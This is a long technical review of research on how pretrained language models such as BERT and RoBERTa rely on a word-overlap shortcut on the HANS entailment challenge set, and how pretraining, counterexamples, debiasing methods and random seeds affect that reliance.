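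It would also mean that pretraining requires a lot of text. The largest corpus in Liu and colleagues' comparison has 1 billion tokens, a small fraction of the 160 GB of text used to pretrain the standard RoBERTa models, so it may cover mostly the range in which such a preference is still forming.

### What counts as size in ALBERT

ALBERT is the main exception to the rule that larger models do better on HANS. Even ALBERT-large, with 17 million parameters, is smaller than BERT-small, yet both ALBERT models get past the flat part of the accuracy curve. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that ALBERT's method of sharing parameters is "truly effective".

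ALBERT has few parameters because it uses the same weights in every layer. ALBERT-base still passes each sentence through 12 layers, each as wide as those of BERT-base, while BERT-small has only four layers, which are two thirds as wide. If size means the amount of processing each sentence gets, ALBERT-base is about as large as BERT-base, and the exception mostly disappears. With Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, the two models score almost the same on HANS, 69.2% and 69.0%.

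Processing can't be the whole explanation, since ALBERT-base is more than 12 points ahead with the standard trainer. ALBERT was also pretrained to predict whether two consecutive sentences were in the right order, in place of BERT's sentence-pair task. That might make a model more sensitive to order in general, though nobody seems to have tested this on HANS.

The small BERTs allow a limited comparison of depth and width. BERT-mini and BERT-small both have four layers, but BERT-small is twice as wide. BERT-medium is as wide as BERT-small and has twice as many layers. With the standard trainer, all three score 50% or 51% on HANS, so neither extra width nor extra depth helped at that scale. Depth and width both increase from BERT-medium to BERT-base and again to BERT-large, so these results don't separate their effects.

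### Chance in pretraining

All of these comparisons use one pretrained copy of each model, although pretraining is partly random. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on MNLI.

Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS varied over a range of nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining run. The researchers also counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer:

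| Test pairs | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment half | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining run lowers agreement by 3.5 percentage points on MNLI and by 6.4 points on the non-entailment half of HANS. Pretraining therefore partly determines a model's HANS score, even when model size and pretraining text are the same.

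This makes small differences between models hard to trust. If 25 runs follow a normal distribution and span 20 points, their standard deviation is about 5 points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7. BERT-large's lead of 24 points over BERT-base after one epoch is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and RoBERTa-large's lead of 72 points is far less likely to be. But RoBERTa-base's lead of 6 points over BERT-base could easily come from chance variation between pretraining runs. The estimate is rough, since other models may vary more or less than BERT-base.

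In the same project, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate versions of each of five runs, saved at regular points during pretraining. Going from 1 million to 2 million pretraining steps raised average MNLI accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4%. Fine-tuning all the intermediate versions and testing them on HANS would show how HANS accuracy changes with the amount of pretraining when the architecture and pretraining text stay the same, which no comparison between existing models can do.

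### Where the largest fine-tuned models stop

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, went far beyond RoBERTa-large. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, including several sizes of T5, a family of models that turn one text into another. The best scores on HANS among models with at least 85% ID accuracy came from three different models, all trained on SNLI:

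| Part of HANS | Best accuracy | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 98.95 | T5-11B |
| Constituent | 71.17 | DeBERTa-v3-large |
| Subsequence | 70.26 | T5-3B |

The paper's summary gives 98.9% accuracy for HANS as a whole, but that is the figure for lexical overlap alone. HANS's three parts are the same size, so even a combination of the three best models would average only 80%.

If a model gets nearly all of the entailment pairs right, an overall accuracy of 70% means it gets only about 40% of the non-entailment pairs right. The largest models get nearly all of the lexical overlap pairs right, such as subject-object swaps, but would still accept most of the false hypotheses in the other two groups.

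For models trained on MNLI, the published results give an upper limit. For each test, Gupta and colleagues list the model whose OOD accuracy was best relative to its ID accuracy. On lexical overlap this was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 98.5%. On the constituent pairs the smallest shortfall was 18.9 points, and on the subsequence pairs 18.3. T5-11B scored 91.5% on MNLI and can't have had a smaller shortfall than that, so its scores were at most:

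- Constituent: 91.5 − 18.9 = 72.6
- Subsequence: 91.5 − 18.3 = 73.2

Even with a perfect score on lexical overlap, its average would be no higher than 82%. RoBERTa-large, which is about 30 times smaller, scored 80% and 82% in Bhargava and colleagues' two sets of experiments. The training setups differed, but there is no sign that accuracy keeps climbing steeply as models get much larger. The climb seems to level off once models reliably classify the lexical overlap pairs correctly.

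This limit depends on the fine-tuning data. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together. This model scored 99.0% on lexical overlap, 97.8% on subsequence and 79.1% on constituent pairs, an average of 92%. By the same reasoning as above, T5-11B trained on SNLI scored at most 70% on the subsequence pairs. The network and its pretraining were the same, so something in WANLI must account for the gain of at least 27 points. The WANLI-trained model's ID accuracy was only 78.3%, but this was measured on WANLI, which is a harder dataset.

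Changing the fine-tuning can also make a much smaller model rely less on the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base alongside a simple model that used the shortcuts they had discovered, to make BERT less likely to learn them. Accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, a bigger gain than Bandel and colleagues got by replacing BERT-base with BERT-large after one epoch. The result varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Overall HANS accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 63.8%, still well below RoBERTa-large, and MNLI accuracy fell by about one point.

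## What counterexamples and longer fine-tuning contribute

A pretrained model that can tell subjects from objects still has to learn during fine-tuning that the difference matters for entailment. Tu and colleagues argue that it learns this from the few counterexamples in MNLI. They think pretraining makes a model better at generalising from patterns that are rare in the training data, but doesn't enable it to extrapolate to patterns that are missing. If they are right, the challenge-set accuracy of a pretrained model fine-tuned without counterexamples should stay in the flat segment.

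### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by overlap, the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They deleted more and more of these pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned each model on the remaining data. As a control, they deleted the same number of pairs at random.

Deleting pairs at random did not lower HANS accuracy, but deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the data deleted, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than the networks without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

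This is strong evidence that pretraining doesn't raise HANS accuracy by itself. It is weaker evidence about the few hundred counterexamples with full overlap, because 6.4% of the training set is about 25,000 pairs, nearly all of which have at least one word in the hypothesis that isn't in the premise.

Deleting counterexamples removes examples from which a model could learn how syntax affects the label, and it also makes the shortcut more reliable on the examples that remain. Once no full-overlap counterexamples are left, the shortcut gives the correct label for every full-overlap training pair, so using syntax on those pairs cannot improve training accuracy, even for a model that has learned the syntax perfectly. Such a model could therefore still score 50% on HANS.

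Tu and colleagues made a much smaller cut to the training data for a different task, deciding whether two questions from the site Quora are paraphrases. They trained BERT-base on the Quora pairs together with several other datasets and tested it on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. It scored 45.9%. Deleting 228 non-paraphrases with full word overlap, 0.06% of the Quora pairs, lowered the score to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore make a large difference, at least on this task.

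### More counterexamples, higher scores

If models learn from counterexamples, they should do best on the parts of HANS that have the most counterexamples in MNLI. The 2019 counts by McCoy and colleagues allow a rough check. Because the heuristics are nested but the three parts of HANS are not, the comparable counts are 261 − 72 = 189 for lexical overlap, 72 − 58 = 14 for subsequences, and 58 for constituents. Tu and colleagues' accuracies on each part, with both labels included, are shown next to these counts.

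| Part of HANS | Matching counterexamples in MNLI | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Constituent | 58 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Both models score highest where counterexamples are most common and lowest where they are rarest. Three groups are too few to prove much, and their sentences also differ in difficulty. But the pattern fits Tu and colleagues' explanation for why better pretraining helps most on lexical overlap. They count 85% of MNLI's full-overlap counterexamples as lexical overlap cases, and suggest that further progress on HANS may require better coverage of the other two groups.

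### Why HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy stops

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping fine-tuning when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore produce a lower HANS score than the model could reach.

To find out why, they tracked counterexamples separately, this time counting every non-entailment pair with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On the development set, accuracy on counterexamples levelled off around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for all pairs. HANS accuracy stops rising at about the same time as counterexample accuracy, as one would expect if it depends on how well the model handles MNLI's own counterexamples.

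The rarity of counterexamples may explain the delay. MNLI has 727 full-overlap counterexamples, so with 32 pairs in a batch, one appears about every 17 batches. Early in training, common pairs dominate the updates. As the model fits them, they contribute less to the loss, and the pairs it still gets wrong account for a growing share of the remaining loss.

Bandel and colleagues compared one epoch of fine-tuning with six for four larger models. Each cell gives the score after one epoch, then after six. The HANS scores cover only the lexical overlap part.

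| Model | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the shortcut early in fine-tuning and abandon it later. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base both had five more passes through the same counterexamples. RoBERTa-base learned a better rule, gaining 67 points on the non-entailment half and losing only one on the entailment half. BERT-base mostly just answered "entailment" less often, so it lost almost as much on the entailment half as it gained on the non-entailment half. BERT-large was in between.

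Tu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 75.8% on the same part of HANS, against 52.8% for the other version, although both scored 84.5% on MNLI. They trained for up to 20 epochs, so BERT-base may first drop the shortcut and only later learn a replacement. Other differences in the training set-up could also explain the gap. Scoring each half after each of 20 epochs would show whether the drop on the entailment half is temporary.

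### Adding counterexamples

The most direct way to address the shortage of counterexamples is to add more to the training data, and with enough of them HANS is easy. When Tu and colleagues trained models on part of HANS, every model quickly reached 100% on the rest. Even ESIM got nearly every item right after McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to MNLI.

Such scores may only show that a model has learned the templates. McCoy and colleagues also tried their augmented models on another test of word overlap, but according to Min and colleagues, the gains carried over only to examples about as long as those in HANS. In 2020, Min and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making counterexamples from MNLI's own sentences.

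One of their transformations swaps subject and object, turning the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labels the pair as non-entailment. Some of the resulting sentences are odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some labels are wrong, as with "meet", because if one person meets another, the reverse is usually true too. MNLI accuracy still stayed at 84%.

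The table shows how BERT-base's accuracy on HANS, in per cent, changed with the number of added pairs.

| HANS items | None | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-entailment: subject-object swaps | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-entailment: relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Non-entailment: passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Non-entailment: all subsequence pairs | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
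| Non-entailment: all constituent pairs | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Entailment: all lexical overlap pairs | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

The gain on relative clauses is the most interesting, because none of the added pairs was designed to teach them. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Min and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the swaps led BERT to use syntactic information it already had. The swaps helped much less on the subsequence and constituent pairs.

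The kind of counterexample seems to matter more than the number. MNLI already has several hundred with full overlap, yet adding 405 of a single type raised accuracy on subject-object swaps from 19% to 100%. Many of the existing ones depend on negation, so they teach a model nothing about word order. When Min and colleagues used the original hypothesis, which has the same words, as the premise for each swapped sentence, BERT reached 73% on non-entailment lexical overlap pairs. With the original MNLI premise, which usually has different words, it reached only 44%. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not significantly improve on the 28% from ordinary fine-tuning.

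Balanced accuracy on the lexical overlap part rose from about 62% to 75%, but overall HANS accuracy rose only from 57% to 62% because accuracy on the entailment half fell. A mixture of swaps and passives did slightly better, at 65%. These differences are not much larger than the uncertainty in the baseline, since it averaged only 52% in the 2025 rerun by Min and colleagues with the same settings.

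Replacing MNLI can have a larger effect. As the previous section described, T5-11B scored at least 27 points higher on HANS's subsequence pairs after training on WANLI than on SNLI. The WANLI-trained model scored 97.8%, so it must have got at least 95% of the non-entailment pairs right, even if it made no errors on the entailment pairs. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counterexamples, but it shows that the largest models' plateau on subsequence pairs is not a limit set by their pretraining.

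Added data can also help without targeting HANS. Tu and colleagues trained models on MNLI jointly with SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS, using a separate output layer for each dataset. BERT-base's HANS accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, while its MNLI accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Most of the gain came from the lexical overlap cases, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the subsequence cases hardly changed. Joint training did not improve RoBERTa-base or RoBERTa-large.

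Although PAWS resembles HANS, it didn't clearly contribute more to BERT's gain than the ordinary Quora pairs did. Leaving out PAWS lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and leaving out the Quora pairs lowered it by 5.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. Tu and colleagues argue that the extra data help a model generalise from the counterexamples in the main training set. Their evidence is that deleting 228 Quora pairs, as described above, removed most of the benefit of joint training. MNLI was one of the additional datasets in that experiment, and deleting 727 counterexamples from it did no more harm than deleting random pairs. They didn't run the matching test for HANS.

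### Reweighting the data that exist

Debiasing methods try to get more out of the counterexamples already in MNLI. A common one, the product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak model that can use only the shortcut. Their predictions are multiplied:

*p*(label) ∝ *p*_main(label) × *p*_shortcut(label)

The main model gets little training signal from pairs that the shortcut model confidently gets right, because the product of the two models' predictions is already close to the correct answer. The signal is strong when the shortcut model is confidently wrong, since the main model has to compensate for the error. Researchers then test the main model alone. The effect resembles giving counterexamples more weight, but the method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

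Another approach, which requires no such knowledge, is to fine-tune BERT further on "forgettable" examples, those that a simpler network never learned or learned and later got wrong. In the forgettable subset that Rajaee and colleagues examined, 1.2% of the pairs were full-overlap counterexamples, about six times the highest estimate for MNLI as a whole.

Min and colleagues' 2020 paper lists BERT-base results for both halves of HANS, averaged over the three heuristics. Learned-Mixin is a product of experts that also learns how much weight to give the shortcut model on each pair.

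| Training | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98 | 15 | 57 |
| 1,215 subject-object swaps | 86 | 38 | 62 |
| Product of experts | 96 | 37 | 67 |
| Learned-Mixin | 78 | 61 | 69 |
| Forgettable examples | 87 | 61 | 74 |

The two methods with the highest non-entailment scores also lose 11 and 20 points on the entailment half, so part of their effect is to make models answer "non-entailment" more often. The product of experts loses almost no accuracy on the entailment half but corrects fewer errors on the non-entailment half.

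More recent methods end up in the same range. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a small model to split the training set. Pairs that it gets wrong count as minority examples and the rest as majority examples. During fine-tuning, they mix BERT's internal representation of each majority example with that of a random minority example that has the same label:

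*z* = (1 − λ) · *f*(majority example) + λ · *f*(minority example)

Here *f* is the representation, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always has the larger weight. With this method, called InterpoLL, BERT-base's HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The main results don't separate the two halves of HANS, so a shift in label preference may account for part of the gain. Mixing random pairs of examples, without looking for counterexamples, raised HANS accuracy to 69.3%, so about half of the gain doesn't depend on targeting rare examples.

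Ravuru and Srivastava started from a lower baseline, with BERT-base at 52.4% on HANS. Their best method raised this to 65.0% by combining a product of experts with weights that balance the labels among pairs with and without each shortcut feature. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for lexical overlap, from 1.4% to 19.3% for subsequences and from 5.3% to 34.7% for constituents. The improved model still misclassified most of the non-entailment pairs in the last two groups.

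Alavi trained BERT on rewrites that change the surface form of a sentence pair but keep its label. Using all 12 types raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Choosing types by their effect on the model's answers did slightly worse, at 62.4%. A version that proposed rewrites from the model's mistakes reached 62.8% but identified only features of style. These rewrites can produce entailment pairs with less word overlap, but they are unlikely to produce the non-entailment pairs with full overlap that MNLI lacks, which may explain the modest gains.

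The final scores are hard to compare because the baselines differ by ten points. The product of experts, which all three groups tested on BERT-base, makes this clear:

| Study | Ordinary fine-tuning | Product of experts | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 | 69.7 | 7.3 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4 | 63.8 | 11.4 |
| Alavi | 59.0 | 69.8 | 10.8 |

The gains are more alike than the baselines, which may differ partly because of the length of fine-tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT for five epochs with an effective batch size of 1,024, or about 1,900 updates. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with batches of 32, or about 245,000 updates, although the version with the best MNLI accuracy may have come earlier. A debiasing method tested against a briefly trained baseline may get credit for an improvement that longer ordinary fine-tuning would also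 have produced. Bandel and colleagues recommend comparing such methods with large models that have had enough training.

A model can score higher on HANS while still encoding the word-overlap shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover word overlap from BERT's representations, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 2.9 and the product of experts scored 3.9. The product of experts still did better on HANS, so it evidently relied on overlap less even though it encoded it more strongly. InterpoLL scored 2.7, too close to ordinary fine-tuning to count as a clear reduction.

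The evidence is mixed on whether retraining only the final layer can fix the problem. Korakakis and colleagues report that this raised HANS accuracy to 72.3%, while Ravuru and Srivastava found no gain on HANS and a loss of 3.4 points on MNLI. The two groups selected the retraining examples differently. If the first result holds more generally, BERT already has much of the information it needs after ordinary fine-tuning.

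### Data and pretraining as joint causes

The rise in accuracy seems to require both pretraining and counterexamples, at least at the number of counterexamples that MNLI provides. Pretrained models fall to about 50% without counterexamples, and BERT-base scores 49.9% with MNLI's counterexamples but no pretraining.

Alavi's linear model of shortcut learning, used earlier to estimate how reliable a word-order cue must be, also shows how the two could trade off. Suppose the full-overlap training pairs include *S* that support the shortcut and *C* that contradict it, and that a model has a syntactic cue that is right with probability *q*. The syntactic cue outweighs overlap when

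*q* / (1 − *q*) > *S* / *C*, which is the same as *C* > *S* · (1 − *q*) / *q*

With the 2,158 supporting pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted, the number of counterexamples needed is:

| Reliability of the syntactic cue | Counterexamples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 540 |
| 90% | 240 |
| 95% | 114 |
| 99% | 22 |

A model needs fewer counterexamples if pretraining makes the syntactic cue more reliable. MNLI's 261 counterexamples would be too few if the cue were 80% reliable but enough if it were 90% reliable, so a gradual improvement in syntax would not affect HANS accuracy until it passed a threshold. With no counterexamples, the model would not favor even a 99% reliable cue, as in the removal experiment. These percentages are again only illustrative, and many of the 261 counterexamples have nothing to do with syntax.

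Models with better pretraining seem to need fewer counterexamples. ESIM, which had no pretraining, needed many HANS-like pairs. BERT-base needed about 400 added examples of subject-object swaps to master them, and RoBERTa-large correctly classified 81% of the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs after one epoch on MNLI alone. Changes to the training procedure also bring smaller gains to models with better pretraining. Joint training added six points to BERT-base and nothing to RoBERTa-base. Ravuru and Srivastava's best method added 13 points to BERT-base and four to RoBERTa-base, and InterpoLL added 13 to BERT-base and five to RoBERTa-large.

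That last comparison has another possible explanation. BERT-base is at the point where HANS accuracy starts to climb, so almost any change might affect its accuracy more than that of a model further up the curve. A shortage of counterexamples also doesn't explain every failure. BERT still has trouble with passives after 1,215 swaps, which may reflect a gap in what it learned during pretraining.

Tu and colleagues' removal experiment varies both pretraining and the number of counterexamples, but only roughly, because the models also differ in size and deletion can only reduce the number of counterexamples. A cleaner experiment would use the intermediate versions of BERT-base that Sellam and colleagues saved during pretraining. Researchers would replace MNLI's full-overlap counterexamples with ordinary non-entailment pairs to keep the dataset's size and label balance the same. They would then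 swap in 0, 50, 150, 500 or 1,500 new counterexamples that depend on syntax, spread evenly over HANS's three heuristics. They would train every model until its accuracy on held-out counterexamples levelled off, then score it on both halves of HANS.

If pretraining lowers the number of counterexamples needed, HANS accuracy should start rising with fewer counterexamples in models with more pretraining, and all models should stay near 50% without any. If pretraining gives a model a preference for syntax that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, accuracy should rise with pretraining even without counterexamples. If models are limited by a lack of syntactic knowledge, versions from early in pretraining should level off on the harder constructions however many counterexamples they get. Testing five saved versions from each of five pretraining runs, with five doses of counterexamples and four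 random seeds, would take 500 fine-tuning runs. Korakakis and colleagues report four hours for an ordinary run on MNLI, so the experiment would take at least 2,000 hours of computing, and several times that with longer fine-tuning.

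## Why models with equal MNLI accuracy differ on HANS

Such an experiment needs several random seeds per condition because BERT-base can score very differently on HANS from one fine-tuning run to the next. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen measured this variation by fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, always for three epochs and from the same pretrained weights. Only the random initial weights of the output layer, or classifier, and the order of the training pairs varied.

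### One hundred runs of BERT-base

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and they largely agreed on individual pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs in the matched development set, all the models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 have high word overlap. In one, the man in the premise leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

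On the entailment half of HANS, no model scored below 93% for any of the three heuristics. Accuracy on the non-entailment half was much less stable. The table gives accuracy in per cent over the 100 runs.

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| – subject-object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
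| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| – relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| – conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| – passives | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All subsequence pairs | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| All constituent pairs | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps, the bottom of this range. A typical run scores about 20%, and with a different random seed, the same experiment could have led researchers to conclude that BERT handles most swaps correctly.

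The effect on balanced accuracy is smaller, because non-entailment lexical overlap pairs make up only a sixth of HANS. A standard deviation of 12 points on those pairs becomes about 2 points overall, so a single run of BERT-base could easily score 4 points above or below the average of 57%. Even a run with the highest score in every group would reach only 65%, below the 69% that Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer averaged.

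The large spread is what one would expect of a model at the bend of the curve. In the invented example used earlier to explain top-label scoring, non-entailment accuracy was Φ(−*m*), where *m* is the model's average log-odds of entailment. Suppose that a change of seed lowers *m* by 0.5:

- From *m* = 3 to 2.5, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.
- From *m* = 0 to −0.5, accuracy rises from 50% to 69%.

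The same random change barely affects accuracy on the flat segment of the curve but has a very large effect further up. BERT-base's accuracy on passives, for example, averages 1% and hardly varies, while the sentence types with averages between 19% and 45% have standard deviations of 14 to 18 points. Zhou and colleagues point out that the similarity of HANS pairs to one another amplifies these swings.

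Random seeds can also affect accuracy on ordinary test sets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4 points, on RTE, an older and much smaller entailment dataset. MNLI is probably large enough that models trained with different seeds give similar answers on ordinary pairs, but it has only a few hundred full-overlap counterexamples, so answers on that kind of pair may vary with the seed as they do with a small dataset.

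### The straight line between two models

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss surface, meaning the training loss as a function of all the model's weights, has many local minima that are equally attractive to BERT. The initial classifier weights and the order of the data would then decide which one a run ends up in. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea using the same 100 models. Their method, linear mode connectivity, works as follows:

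1. Take two fine-tuned models, A and B, with the same architecture, so that every weight in A has a counterpart in B.
2. Build intermediate models by mixing the weights: **θ**(α) = α**θ**_A + (1 − α)**θ**_B. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two. The intermediate models get no further training.
3. Measure the loss of each intermediate model. Juneja and colleagues moved α in steps of 0.1 and tested every model on a line with the same 512 pairs.
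4. Compare the results with a straight line drawn between the losses of A and B. If the loss rises above that line, there is a barrier between the models. If it doesn't, they are linearly connected and lie in the same basin, a region of low loss.

Comparing the loss along the line only with the loss at its endpoints can miss a barrier. Suppose that A and B both have a loss of 0.50, and that the loss falls to 0.40 a quarter of the way along, rises to 0.48 in the middle and falls to 0.40 again. The loss never exceeds 0.50, but the two low points are separated by a barrier of 0.08. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any part of the line.

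Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that scored best on non-entailment lexical overlap pairs with the five that scored worst. Models within each group were well connected, but there were barriers in MNLI loss between the groups, so MNLI pairs alone can separate models whose MNLI accuracy is nearly the same. These barriers are exceptions to the usual expectation that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint will be connected. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the connectivity of such models as considerably stronger than that of independently trained models, which is why researchers can often average their weights.

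The researchers grouped all 100 models by their convexity gaps and got clusters of 88 and 12 models. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy on non-entailment lexical overlap pairs, and the smaller one averaged 9.6%. None of the 12 models scored above about 16%.

The models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster is aware of syntax and the smaller one is not. A model must recognise clauses to adopt the rule that a premise entails its own clauses, whereas the smaller cluster seems to treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. But a model that strictly followed the lexical overlap rule would fail on constituent pairs too, because a clause of the premise contains only words from the premise. The 12 models may be reacting to single words such as "unless", which would help on some constituent pairs without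 a grasp of syntax. The "syntax-aware" models also still accept about 70% of the false hypotheses in the lexical overlap group.

The difference between the clusters accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy, calculated from their sizes, means and standard deviations (11.0 and 3.3 points). Most of the remaining variance is among the 88 models in the larger cluster.

The 12 models may simply be worse overall. They average 83.9% on MNLI, against 84.4% for the others. Measured in standard deviations of the larger cluster, the MNLI gap (2.5) is bigger than the HANS gap (1.9). Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that accuracy on non-entailment constituent pairs falls as MNLI accuracy rises, which differences in overall quality alone can't explain. They also concede that they measured MNLI accuracy and convexity gaps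 on the same development set, which makes the two harder to separate.

The objection may be partly right. A gap of 20.5 points on a sixth of HANS is 3.4 points of balanced accuracy, and it accompanies a half-point difference in MNLI accuracy. That is about seven HANS points per MNLI point, close to the steepest slope between different BERT models. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore be the same rise in HANS accuracy with MNLI accuracy, but within one architecture, though the opposite trend on constituent pairs would reduce the slope.

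A run that does unusually well on HANS doesn't necessarily generalise better elsewhere. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on small samples of MNLI or SNLI and tested them repeatedly during training. For each out-of-distribution test, they calculated how far accuracy was above or below what in-distribution accuracy predicted, then correlated these differences across tests. Some pairs of tests had a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations didn't get stronger with model size.

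### Whether a run can leave its basin

To see whether low-scoring models only needed more training, Juneja and colleagues followed BERT models during fine-tuning on Quora question pairs, where they also found two clusters. Some models near the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the better one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Longer training may therefore help some runs and not others, although the researchers tracked only three epochs and did not repeat this test on MNLI.

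Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss between a model that scores low on HANS and one that scores high, so the basins are connected. A loss barrier separates the clusters only along the straight path between models.

RoBERTa showed no clear clusters and did much better on the lexical overlap pairs, so separate basins may be typical of models with less pretraining. In BERT, training the classifier alone before the rest of the network shrank the barriers and removed the strong clustering, but changed scores on the lexical overlap pairs only slightly. The random initial classifier weights therefore seem to be a major cause of the clusters but a much smaller cause of BERT's low scores.

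*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) also links connectivity to generalisation. It compares adapters trained on English with adapters trained on one of nine other languages. On NLI, the English adapter works in the other language, and there is no barrier between the two adapters. On maths problems, the adapters are not connected. The NLI result shows that separate fine-tuning runs can end up in one basin even when their training languages differ, though it doesn't test word overlap.

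### A shared core of attention heads

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked inside a single model rather than comparing whole models, as linear connectivity does. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and, like Tu and colleagues, saw HANS accuracy rise long after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. The final model scored 83.3% on MNLI. It scored 86.7% on subject-object swaps, well above the best of the 100 three-epoch runs.

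They then searched for smaller networks within this model. A program switched off a chosen share of the model's components by replacing each one's output with its average value, and looked for the combination that best preserved the full model's predictions. The remaining weights did not change. The program could remove attention heads or whole feed-forward layers, but it removed only heads. They ran it with 12 random seeds at each level of pruning.

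With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. One scored 41.4% on subject-object swaps and 18.0% on constituent pairs with "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. Removing 70% of the components from the full model, which was on the rising segment, produced subnetworks that would fit on the flat segment, with scores of 74% to 76% on MNLI and close to zero on almost every type of non-entailment pair.

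Bhaskar and colleagues used these subnetworks to test an explanation borrowed from work on *grokking*, in which a small network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalise. According to this explanation, the model contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the better rule, and training eventually favours the better one. If so, the subnetworks should share few parts, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model's accuracy should shrink as the model starts to generalise.

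Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed completely on HANS. If the 12 smallest subnetworks had each kept a random 30% of BERT-base's 144 heads, the expected number shared by all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008. The nine heads were also present just before HANS accuracy began to rise. As it rose, the number of components needed to match the model on HANS increased sharply, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

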